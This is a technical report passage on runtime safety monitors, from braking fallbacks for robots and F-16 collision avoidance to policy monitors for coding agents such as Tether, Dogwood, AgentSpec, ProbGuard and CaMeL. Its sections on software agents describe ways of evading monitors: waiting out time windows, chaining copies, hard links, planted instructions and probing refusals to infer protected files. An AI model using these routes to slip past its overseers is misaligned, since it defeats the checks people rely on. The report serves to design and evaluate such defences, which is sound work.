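The robot is moving at 2 m/s. The delay before braking is 0.2 s, made up of 0.1 s until the next check and up to 0.1 s for the monitor to calculate and the brakes to engage. The model might be commanding full acceleration, 1 m/s², throughout that delay.

- During the delay, the robot covers 2 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.42 m, and its speed rises to 2.2 m/s.
- While braking at 2 m/s², it covers 2.2² / (2 × 2) = 1.21 m.
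- The scanner may overstate the clearance by 0.1 m.

The total is 1.73 m, so the monitor applies the brakes when the measured clearance falls below that figure.

A monitor that assumes the worst command never has to interpret the model's output, and here the assumption adds only 0.23 m to the clearance the robot needs. If the monitor instead read the command and found that it held the speed constant, the robot would need 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.5 m.

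Errors in the physical assumptions have larger effects. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 2.13 m of clearance, and a monitor that still uses 1.73 m could stop it 0.4 m too late. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.08 m in the 1.3 s it takes to stop, which raises the required clearance to 3.81 m. Driving at 1 m/s reduces the required clearance to 1.96 m, even with the person walking toward the robot.

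### Choosing the fallback and returning control

Unlike the warehouse robot, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot reach safety by stopping, so its fallback might be to fly in circles where there is nothing to hit. Hobbs and colleagues also give the example of a spacecraft that retreats to an orbit where it stays at a distance from another craft.

Some fallbacks are much weaker. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its most extreme safety measure is to turn the pump off, because it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The monitor therefore has to refuse an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues count a state as recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar would stay above a lower limit with the pump off.

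A fallback can also cause harm of its own. Full braking might tip a tall stack of bins onto someone, in which case the designer has to use a gentler deceleration and accept a longer stopping distance. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, raise a different problem. Existing methods for designing backup controllers, they argue, set no deadline for recovery. They use a function V that measures how far the system is from its desired state, and require it to shrink by at least a fixed fraction α at every step:

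V[k+1] ≤ (1 − α) V[k]

With α = 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

The designer must also decide when the model gets control back. Once the robot has stopped, the formula requires only 0.13 m of clearance. If the monitor returned control as soon as its check passed, a robot standing half a metre from a pallet could creep forward, brake and creep forward again. In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues instead use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, their simulated rover brakes when its nearest sensor reading is about to fall below 0.41 m, and the neural network regains control only when that reading reaches 0.81 m. Meanwhile, the fallback turns the rover to a clear heading and drives on, so it does not stay stuck in front of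 the obstacle.

### Four ways to decide

Not every machine has a simple formula like the one for stopping distance. The table compares four ways for a monitor to decide whether the fallback can still work.

| Method | What the designer must know | Cost while running | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed safe set | The machine's motion and limits and the shape of the hazard, all in advance | Very low, often a single formula | The set is too small to be useful, or a changed load or floor has made it wrong |
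| Reachability computed online | A motion model with error bounds, the fallback's control law and a small set of safe end states | A forecast at every check | The forecast is inaccurate or arrives too late |
| Control barrier function | A function that marks out the safe set, and how each command changes it | Usually an optimisation problem at every step | No available command satisfies the condition, or the solver fails |
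| Black-Box Simplex | A motion model with error bounds, a way to recognise a safe plan, and one safe plan to start from | Building and checking a whole plan at every step | The machine keeps following old plans and gets little done, or the motion model is wrong |

The stopping-distance rule is an example of a **precomputed safe set**. The designer works out the formula once, and the monitor only inserts the speed and compares the result with the clearance. This is easy for a robot whose relevant state is two numbers. For a machine with many moving parts, the calculation may be intractable or produce a set much smaller than the true safe set. Hobbs and colleagues say that more complex systems must rely increasingly on simulation at runtime.

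A monitor can compute reachability online, starting from a small *backup set* of states that are easy to prove safe, such as standing still with the brakes on. It forecasts whether the fallback could reach the backup set from the present state. Let φ(t) be the state after the fallback has been in control for time t. The monitor accepts the present state if φ(t) obeys the safety rule for every t from 0 to T and φ(T) is in the backup set. Adding a shelf to the warehouse changes only the forecast's input data.

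If the sensor readings or the motion are uncertain, the monitor has to calculate the whole region the machine could reach, not just one simulated path. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, did this for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables between them. On a laptop, the calculation took about 1.5 ms with sensor error and 2 ms with disturbances to the motion. However, errors in measured speed make the region grow as the forecast gets longer, so a monitor that forecasts far ahead can reject safe commands. A simulation also checks only separate moments, so the designer has to leave a margin for what could happen between them.

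**Control barrier function.** The first two methods usually work as a switch, but a barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy the following inequality, where α is a positive constant:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

h may fall quickly when the system is far from danger, but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero and may not fall at all at zero. The monitor chooses the command closest to the model's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

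If we ignore the delay and the sensor error, h = d − v²/(2b) for the robot, where d is the clearance. The inequality then becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1), where u is the commanded acceleration. With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the robot may not accelerate when it is 3 m from the pallet. If it is still moving at 2 m/s, it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more at 2 m, and at the full 2 m/s² at 1 m. Under the same assumptions, a switch would not intervene until 1 m, when it would apply full braking.

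This smoother behaviour requires a suitable function h, and Adhikary and Dey point out that finding one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They also say that solving for the control action in real time is computationally challenging when the designer combines barriers with stability requirements. Mehmood and colleagues add that at some step the optimisation problem may have no solution, or the numerical solver may perform badly. For example, if a second barrier keeps the robot ahead of a forklift following close behind, one barrier may require braking while the other forbids it.

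**Black-Box Simplex.** The other methods depend on facts that the designer has to prove in advance, about the fallback or about h. Black-Box Simplex instead checks one concrete plan at a time and always keeps the last one that passed. Each step goes as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also untrusted, extends this command into a plan that should end safely. For the warehouse robot, this could be "carry out the command for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill and stay there".
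3. The monitor checks that the plan is safe at every step and remains safe forever after its last command. If it passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails or the check runs out of time, the monitor keeps the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the last one left, which the machine repeats.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that the first plan is safe and the monitor accepts only safe plans. Every command the machine carries out then comes from a plan that has passed the check, so a bad planner can stop the work but cannot cause an accident. However, the proof covers only the disturbances in the motion model. If the model assumes that obstacles stand still and a person steps into the aisle, the machine may hit them while following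 the stored plan.

### The F-16 study of Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues tested this method on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle and fly toward its centre at 807 feet per second. The untrusted controller steers each one toward a point beyond the opposite side, so they would collide without intervention.

The planner, a good example of an unreliable fallback, uses neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has considered only two aircraft, and its rules assume that an aircraft can start turning immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The monitor requires aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart and accepts a plan only if they end up flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. In the first stored plan, every aircraft circles clockwise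 indefinitely.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the neural networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent all of them on a long detour. Black-Box Simplex let them stay much closer to their intended paths. With 15 aircraft, the repeated checks produced an unprogrammed traffic pattern like a roundabout.

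The separation of 1,500.5 feet was achieved in simulation and exceeds the requirement by only half a foot. The monitor checked the plans by simulating a deterministic model of the aircraft, so the result does not cover wind gusts or errors in measured position. Calculating whole reachable regions would cover both and was feasible for the simple robots, but Mehmood and colleagues call it intractable for large nonlinear systems like this one.

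The checks can also take too long. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a computer simulates 15 aircraft one after another, a one-minute plan takes about 16 seconds to check, but the controller makes a new decision every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe, but only by following their stored plan most of the time. Running the 15 simulations in parallel would reduce the check to just over a second.

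### Ground collision avoidance in service

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, works by online forecast. It has been in service on F-16s since autumn 2014. It continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path would cut into the terrain or the safety buffer around it, the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

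Engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it leaves little to calculate in flight. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots also trusted it because it matched their own training. Systems for less agile aircraft may choose among three or more manoeuvres. They commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then fly it.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a component it relies on has failed. A false alarm near the ground or beside a tanker could cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent. Pilots who distrust the system can also turn it off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

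In a 1995 study to find out what counts as interference, pilots dove toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would barely clear the ground. If the system acts within that limit, an attentive pilot would already have reacted, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

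The recovery in May 2016 shows that the design can work in service, but estimating its failure rate would require counting the dives in which the system acted too late or not at all. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable, but that figure may not be the share of crashes it would prevent.

Two of Auto GCAS's design choices do not carry over to a generative model. The F-16 pilot can interrupt the recovery or switch the system off, but a robot's monitor must not let the model it guards do either. Auto GCAS also has to leave the pilot in control when one of its components fails, because an aircraft cannot stop in midair. A warehouse robot's monitor should instead apply the brakes when the laser scanner stops responding, because the robot can stop.

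### Passing information from the monitor to the model

A monitor that uses only speeds and distances intervenes more often than it needs to. Several designs try to reduce unnecessary interventions by letting the monitor and the model exchange information. Sending information from the monitor to the model carries the least risk, because the monitor still checks every command.

In Neural Simplex, the 2019 design by Phan and colleagues, the neural controller learns from its refused commands. While the fallback is driving, the controller keeps proposing commands that are not carried out, and a training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. In 10,000 simulated rover runs, the monitor intervened in 456, which led to about 71,000 training updates. The researchers tested the controller without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining,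 it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970.

A monitor that corrects a model during training without penalizing its bad commands can leave the model dependent on those corrections. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, some controllers trained with a monitor that replaced each bad command with a good one, and they learned only from the replacements. When tested afterwards, these controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Controllers that received a penalty for each bad command proposed none.

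Neural Simplex keeps the monitor almost fully independent of the controller, because the decision to brake does not depend on the controller performing well. However, retraining changes the controller while the system is in use, and a later section explains how this affects the monitor's coverage.

The monitor can also send the model the reason it refused a command. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car whose planner has missed an obstacle in its lane. The safety layer sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which proposes a new route. If the new route passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car brakes. The car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. This method also preserves the safety layer's independence, since the layer checks the new route like any other proposal.

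### Using the model's perception to relax a check

Bansal and colleagues also send information in the other direction. They build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that places a rule-based safety layer beside a learned driving model. The layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a classical algorithm. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The designer can use this condition to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

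Perception Simplex brakes hard even for some obstacles in adjacent lanes, because the safety layer has no information about lanes. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the driving model detects. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

The researchers tested this with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that turns camera and laser data into steering and braking commands. They made the model miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the model alone hit it every time, while the two safety layers, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, both stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed one run in ten and Synergistic Simplex completed seven, with no collisions.

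This gain depends on correct lane detection. If the model places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the safety layer may ignore something directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that assuming correct lane detection is like assuming working brakes. They prove that the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection is faulty.

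But their own analysis shows what the system loses when both kinds of detection fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so if the safety layer does not catch it, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe driving is then:

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
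- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with the driving model alone

For example, if f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three results are 0.10, 0.505 and 0.91, so the new link makes the safety layer much less useful.

Whether this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither feeds into the other, even if both depend on the same input. In TransFuser++, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unfamiliar street could cause errors in both at once. The tests don't show how often this would happen, because they took place in clear daylight without traffic and assumed correct lane detection and working sensors.

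Synergistic Simplex does not meet this report's definition of an isolated monitor because its guarantee assumes that one of the model's outputs is correct. A warehouse designer can often get the same benefit without that assumption. If the aisles are fixed, the monitor can decide which obstacles are in the robot's way using a surveyed map and its own measurement of the robot's position.

### Letting the model influence a small verified controller

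The third option lets the safety function receive a signal from the model, but the safety function must be safe for every value the signal could take. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a version called FEARL. A large model condenses the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A much smaller neural network, the safety module, then chooses the robot's action based on these numbers and the readings of simple sensors such as a laser scanner.

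The small network has two layers of 32 units, so a verification program can analyse it. If s stands for the sensor readings and z for the model's signal, the requirement has this form:

for every s in a given danger region and every permitted z, the action chosen from (s, z) is not an unsafe one.

A rule in the monitor might forbid driving forward when the scanner detects an obstacle directly ahead. The large model can influence which way the robot turns, but no signal from it should be able to make the robot drive into the obstacle.

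Training did not produce a network that met this requirement everywhere. For a simulated indoor robot with a vision-language-action model, the verification program certified 91.2% of the possible inputs. For the rest, a runtime shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Adding the shield reduced safety violations from 2.7% of runs to none, but it also reduced task completion from 80.1% to 68.2%.

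Even rare interventions by a shield can prevent a robot from finishing its task. In experiments by Corsi and colleagues, the shield changed only 1.13% of the actions of a simulated robot with a vision-language-action model. This avoided violations in 2.7% of runs but reduced the robot's performance by 11.9 percentage points. Corsi and colleagues describe the performance loss across their experiments as small, which fits only their other simulated robots, which lost at most 2.4 points.

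A related version also ran on a real robot, which had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on and collided in 27.8% of runs with it off. The robot completed 61.1% of its tasks either way. Eighteen runs are too few to show that the risk of collision is low, since a robot that collides in 15% of runs would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision.

FEARL keeps more independence than Synergistic Simplex because it does not need the model's signal to be correct. But its certificate is weaker than a proof for every signal, because the verification program only samples the inputs. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, counting all inputs equally. A model that often sends signals from the unsafe part could cause violations much more than 0.5% of the time, and the shield would not catch them because it does not check actions in the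 certified region.

Corsi and colleagues' bound on the violation rate includes a factor for how heavily the robot's time is concentrated on particular inputs. That factor depends on the large model, so engineers have to estimate the violation rate again when the model changes, even though the certificate for an unchanged safety module remains valid. Designers can avoid this by running the shield on every action. This takes more computation, but the guarantee then depends only on the shield.

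## Designing the monitor for a software agent

A coding agent's monitor has to determine what each command would do and where confidential data has gone, without an equation of motion to rely on.

### Lists of allowed tools and arguments

The simplest monitor compares each request with a list of allowed tools and arguments. For the agent with the confidential server inventory, the list might allow it to read the data folder, write to a scratch folder and upload only the status report to one outside site.

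Such a list is a *stateless* policy, because its decision π(a) depends only on the current request a. In the server-inventory example, the agent uploads the report file, overwrites it with the inventory and uploads the file again. The first and third requests are identical (a₁ = a₃), so the list gives them the same decision, π(a₁) = π(a₃). Allowing both uploads leaks the inventory, while refusing both prevents the agent from publishing a harmless report. A *stateful* policy π(s, a) also depends on a record s of earlier events, which the monitor updates after each allowed action.

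Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, is stateless. Sistla and colleagues wrote a Cedar policy for the example that permits uploads of the report to the outside site and forbids uploads from the data folder. The policy allows both the first and third uploads. They found the same gap in OpenShell, a sandbox from Nvidia that confines an agent to certain folders and network addresses. OpenShell can inspect the body of an upload, but its rules cannot relate that body to the inventory.

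Stateless policies are still useful for actions that are never acceptable, such as deleting a production database. They are also easier to analyse. Cedar comes with a verified analysis tool that can check, for example, whether one policy permits any single request that another forbids.

### Rules about past actions

Dogwood, also from Amazon Web Services, extends Cedar with rules about earlier tool calls. A rule can forbid uploading a file if the agent has copied the inventory into it and has not overwritten it since. This distinguishes the first upload from the third, but by default the rule covers only copies made in the past 24 hours, so an agent that waits longer can upload the file.

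The rule also covers only a single copy. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the designer needs a second rule that links the two steps. If m kinds of action can move data, covering every chain of up to k steps takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and four steps, that is 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five steps. The designer could instead forbid uploading any file written since the agent read the inventory. This covers chains of any length, but it also blocks a report that the agent copied from a public template.

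Dogwood also depends on what the agent's software records. If the agent has a general shell, each recorded event is just a line of text, and a rule that looks for one copy command misses another command with the same effect. Amazon's Strands Box adds a shell that records which files each command reads and writes, but only for the commands it implements itself. An archiving program such as tar runs in a separate sandbox that records no file events.

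This account of Cedar, Dogwood and Strands Box comes from the developers of a competing system. They compared the policy languages on small examples and did not run Dogwood or Strands Box on their benchmarks, because Strands Box does not support arbitrary Linux programs.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind with university co-authors, attaches a *label* to each file and updates the label as data moves. The labels are ordered, and in the simplest version Public is below Sensitive. When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the higher of the two labels, written a ⊔ b.

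The monitor keeps a label σ(r) for every file or network address r. It also keeps a label T for the agent's *context*, the text that the language model has read so far. T starts at the lowest level. The main update rules are:

| Action | Change to the labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) | The model has now seen the contents |
| Copy file r to file d | σ(d) becomes σ(r), or the folder's label if that is higher | The data moved without passing through the model |
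| Write to file r from the context | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T | The model may have written down anything it has read |
| Upload file r | No change | The policy has to decide before the data leaves |

The rule for uploads to an outside site then needs only one condition, T ⊔ σ(r) = Public. Because labels carry over to copies, this condition covers chains of copies of any length. The agent can still upload a report copied from a public template, as long as it has not read anything sensitive.

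If the agent copies the inventory, only the copy becomes Sensitive, but if it prints the inventory on the screen, T becomes Sensitive. The monitor then blocks every later upload to an outside site, even of unchanged files, because it cannot detect whether the language model has put what it read into its next command.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. Tether's benchmark policy marks some sources as Untrusted and stops the agent from gaining administrator rights once it has read anything from them. A planted instruction in an untrusted web page may still cause the model to request those rights, but the monitor will block the request because the agent has read the page.

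### Trial execution in Tether

Labels are useful only if the monitor can tell what a command does, and the text of a shell command often does not show this. Running the command would show it, but by then the harm might be done. Tether therefore runs each command on trial:

1. It places a disposable layer over the file system. The command sees the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
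2. It runs the command and records its *system calls*, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network.
3. It follows data from process to process and keeps a list of the files each process has read. A process that has read one file and then writes another counts as copying the first to the second.
4. When the command tries to send something over the network, a proxy holds the request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far against the policy, then forwards or drops the request.
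5. When the command finishes, Tether checks all its actions. If the policy allows them, it commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The server-inventory example takes three commands. The first uses the program curl to upload the status report. Tether records that curl opened the report, read it, connected to the site and sent data. It then translates these calls into one action, upload(report, site). The report is labeled Public, so the proxy forwards the request.

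The second command copies the inventory over the report. Tether detects that one file was opened and read and another written, and infers copy(inventory, report). No rule forbids this, so Tether commits the change and labels the report Sensitive. The third command is identical to the first and produces the same action, but the report is now labeled Sensitive, so the proxy drops the request and the inventory stays on the machine.

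System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written text depended on what it read. Step 3 therefore assumes that it did. If a script reads the inventory and then writes an unrelated line to a log file, the log file is still labelled Sensitive.

Tether cannot undo a network request once the proxy has forwarded it during a trial run. If a script uploads a harmless file and then tries to change the system's password file, Tether can discard the file change, but the upload has already happened. This is safe only if the policy would have allowed the upload as a separate command. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests, and real use would require a proxy that can decrypt all of it. Tether also blocks shared memory entirely, because programs can use it to move data without the usual system calls.

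### The evaluation of Tether

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks that pair ordinary tasks with harmful side tasks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of system-administration tasks, Tether blocked all 199 attacks and stopped 5 of 218 harmless runs, or 2.3%. On LinuxArena, which simulates production software environments, it blocked all 145 attacks and stopped 69 of 1,372 harmless runs, or 5.0%.

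Many of the false interventions resulted from the policy rather than from tracking errors. In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent changed a protected system file without being asked to, for example while installing a package. In 7, it contacted a site the task did not mention. In the other 17, it read secret or sensitive files, as in the whole-disk search described earlier.

These figures cover only the runs that Tether could trace completely. The researchers excluded runs that used background processes or databases, needed outside services they could not simulate, or could not be replayed to the end. They do not report how many runs this removed. Apart from the runs that depend on content (28.2% and 22.1%, as mentioned earlier), a stricter policy that forbids background processes and databases could intercept another 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. The researchers give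 no run counts for these percentages either.

The 100% detection rate therefore applies to only one class of attack. If q is the share of all attacks in this class and r is the detection rate for the rest, the overall rate is q + (1 − q)r. Suppose that half of all attacks are in the class and that 28% of the others depend on content. Tether would then catch at most 86% of all attacks. To reach 86%, it would have to refuse every background process and database connection, including those in harmless runs. An agent that maintains a web shop could hardly work under that policy.

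Even within the class, the result does not show that misses are rare. Normally, 344 attacks without a miss would put the miss rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. But a language model helped draft the policy, and the researchers revised it after seeing how it performed on benchmark runs, so the runs are not a fresh sample. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by setting each task's labels from the description of the main task without using the description of the attack.

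Recorded runs also don't show how an agent would react to a refusal. In a separate test, the researchers told a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The first version of Tether let 40% of the attacks through, partly because it did not follow hard links, which give one file a second name. After two revisions, no attack succeeded. A second language model had discarded any action outside Tether's scope, so this result has the same limit as the main one.

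### AgentSpec, ProbGuard and CaMeL

Other designs divide the fixed and learned parts differently. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. One example rule runs before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model examine its own plan. Self-examination is unsuitable for an isolated monitor because it returns the decision to the guarded model.

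Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent that they instructed to do risky things. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, because the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses.

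AgentSpec's widely quoted precision of 95.56% and recall of 70.96% are for rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated household robots. Nearly all of these rules' interventions were justified, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. With hand-written rules, the robots carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and their success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

For a coding agent, the weak point is the rule's condition. AgentSpec's example condition for file deletion matches a particular command in the program's text, so a program that deletes files another way would pass the check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking data through the program would make such checks more accurate. AgentSpec could use the actions Tether infers as its events, so that its rules could refer to effects instead of text.

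ProbGuard tries to intervene before any rule is broken. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, have an expert choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then learns from recorded runs how often the agent moves from one state to another. If it has seen nᵢ moves out of state i, of which nᵢⱼ went to state j, and kᵢ moves out of i are possible at all, its estimate is:

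P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet. ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

In household tasks without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at any estimate below 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.60% and completed runs to 10.42%. When it instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and 47.74% were completed. The warning preserves most of the agent's usefulness, but the model may not follow it.

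Wang, Wei and colleagues prove that, given enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's estimate of the chance of staying safe is probably close to the true chance. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 per task, so the proof does not cover them. The proof also assumes that the agent's next move depends only on the present state. A new version of the model may behave differently in the same state, and an attacker can deliberately make it do so. Because the estimate depends on assumptions about the guarded model, an isolated monitor can use a low estimate as a reason to stop the agent early, but cannot use a high one as a reason to relax a rule. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household robots and simulated cars, but not on software agents.

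CaMeL changes how the agent itself is built. According to *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), it derives the steps of a task from the user's request and prevents outside text from changing them. A separate interpreter carries out the steps and restricts where each piece of data may go. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, and the page contains a planted instruction to upload the inventory. The plan has no upload step and the page can't add one, so the agent doesn't upload the inventory.

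This works best when the request determines the steps. A coding agent that has to fix a failing test usually cannot plan its edits before it has read the test's output, which may contain planted text. Sistla and colleagues add that such designs assume every tool's effects are known in advance, and a general shell does not meet that assumption. If the planning model itself puts a harmful upload in the plan, only the restrictions on data can stop it.

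| System | Fixed | Learned | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Policy, label updates and translation of system calls | Nothing that decides during a run | Properties of the policy over any sequence of inferred actions, but not the translation |
| Cedar | Policy and the program that evaluates it | Nothing | Properties of single requests |
| Dogwood with Strands Box | Policy and the record of past events | Nothing | Nothing about sequences of actions, according to Sistla and colleagues |
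| AgentSpec | Events, conditions and most responses | Rules, if a model writes them, and self-examination | The language has a formal definition, but no proof covers the conditions |
| ProbGuard | Conditions, unsafe states and threshold | Probabilities of moving between states | Accuracy of the estimate, given enough runs |
| CaMeL | Interpreter and restrictions on data | The model that plans the steps | Chinaei describes protection by architecture and mentions no proof |

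Tether's proof therefore covers only what happens after the step that had the hard-link error. If the translation misses a copy, the policy works correctly on a wrong label and allows the upload. A later section covers these proofs and their assumptions.

### Information leaked through refusals

A monitor can also leak information by refusing a request. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent request a salary file and the monitor blocks the request. None of the file's contents reach the agent. But if the monitor returns "access denied" for a protected file and "no such file" for a missing one, the agent can infer that the salary file exists and reveal this in a message to an outsider. Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering.

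Labels alone do not catch a leak through a refusal, because no data moves from the file to the message. In Tether, a refused action leaves every label unchanged. Sistla and colleagues prove this property and consider it desirable because it keeps a failed attempt from corrupting the monitor's record. But it also means that the agent's context stays labeled Public even when the agent learns something confidential from a refusal.

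One refusal reveals little, but an agent can make many requests. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to map much of what a system protects. Chinaei also cites evidence that language-model agents can infer a hidden monitor's presence from refusals alone.

Chinaei's remedy, the Agentic Reference Monitor, treats a refusal as an event that can influence later actions. It keeps a graph of tool calls and the data that passes between them. When it refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call, in case the refusal influenced that call. It then refuses any call that such a link leads to. The monitor blocked every attack in three hand-made scenarios, one of which was a leak through a refusal, and took less than a millisecond per decision. A simpler monitor, which only checked whether a value had appeared before, blocked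 none of the attacks.

The monitor guesses the link between a refusal and the next call from their timing, because it has no access to the model's reasoning. An agent may evade the check by making one harmless call before sending its message. False refusals could be a worse problem. Chinaei's algorithm, as written, refuses any call that follows a refusal, and each new refusal counts against the next call, so one mistake could block the agent for the rest of its run. To prevent this, a designer would have to apply the check only to actions that send information out, or clear the link after a person has reviewed it. Chinaei reports no rate of false interventions and did not test the monitor with a live model.

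A simpler measure is to make refusals less informative. The monitor can give the same reply for every path outside the workspace, and decide before checking whether the file exists. If the decision depends only on a published rule and the text of the path, the agent learns only what it could have worked out beforehand. This is harder for a monitor that uses trial runs, because a trial gives different results for a missing file and a protected one. Such a monitor can at least bound how much the agent learns by limiting the number of refusals in one run of the agent.

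### Comparison with language-model judges

The totals given earlier for Sistla and colleagues' comparison of Tether with a language-model judge, Claude Code's Auto Mode, hide a large difference between the two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
| | Judge, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Judge, written policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
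| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% | 5.0% |
| | Judge, default rules | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Judge, written policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

LinuxArena supplied 86% of the harmless runs, so the judge's overall rate of false interventions mostly reflects its performance there. The judge did far worse on system administration. With default rules, its false interventions came mainly from blocking file edits that the task description explicitly allowed, and editing system files is a normal part of an administrator's work. With the written policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs but applied the list of approved sites inconsistently. An organisation that chose a judge based on the LinuxArena figures could get a very different result on its own servers.

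**Overhead.** According to Chinaei, a single call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, while a check of fixed rules takes less than a millisecond. Tether's trial runs add more overhead than such a check. Sistla and colleagues say that recording system calls slowed their experiments significantly, but give no timings and no comparison with the judge.

The fixed monitor also needs more preparation than a judge, which works with its default rules from the first day. Tether's policy has 24 rules, and someone has to set labels and approved sites for each task. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

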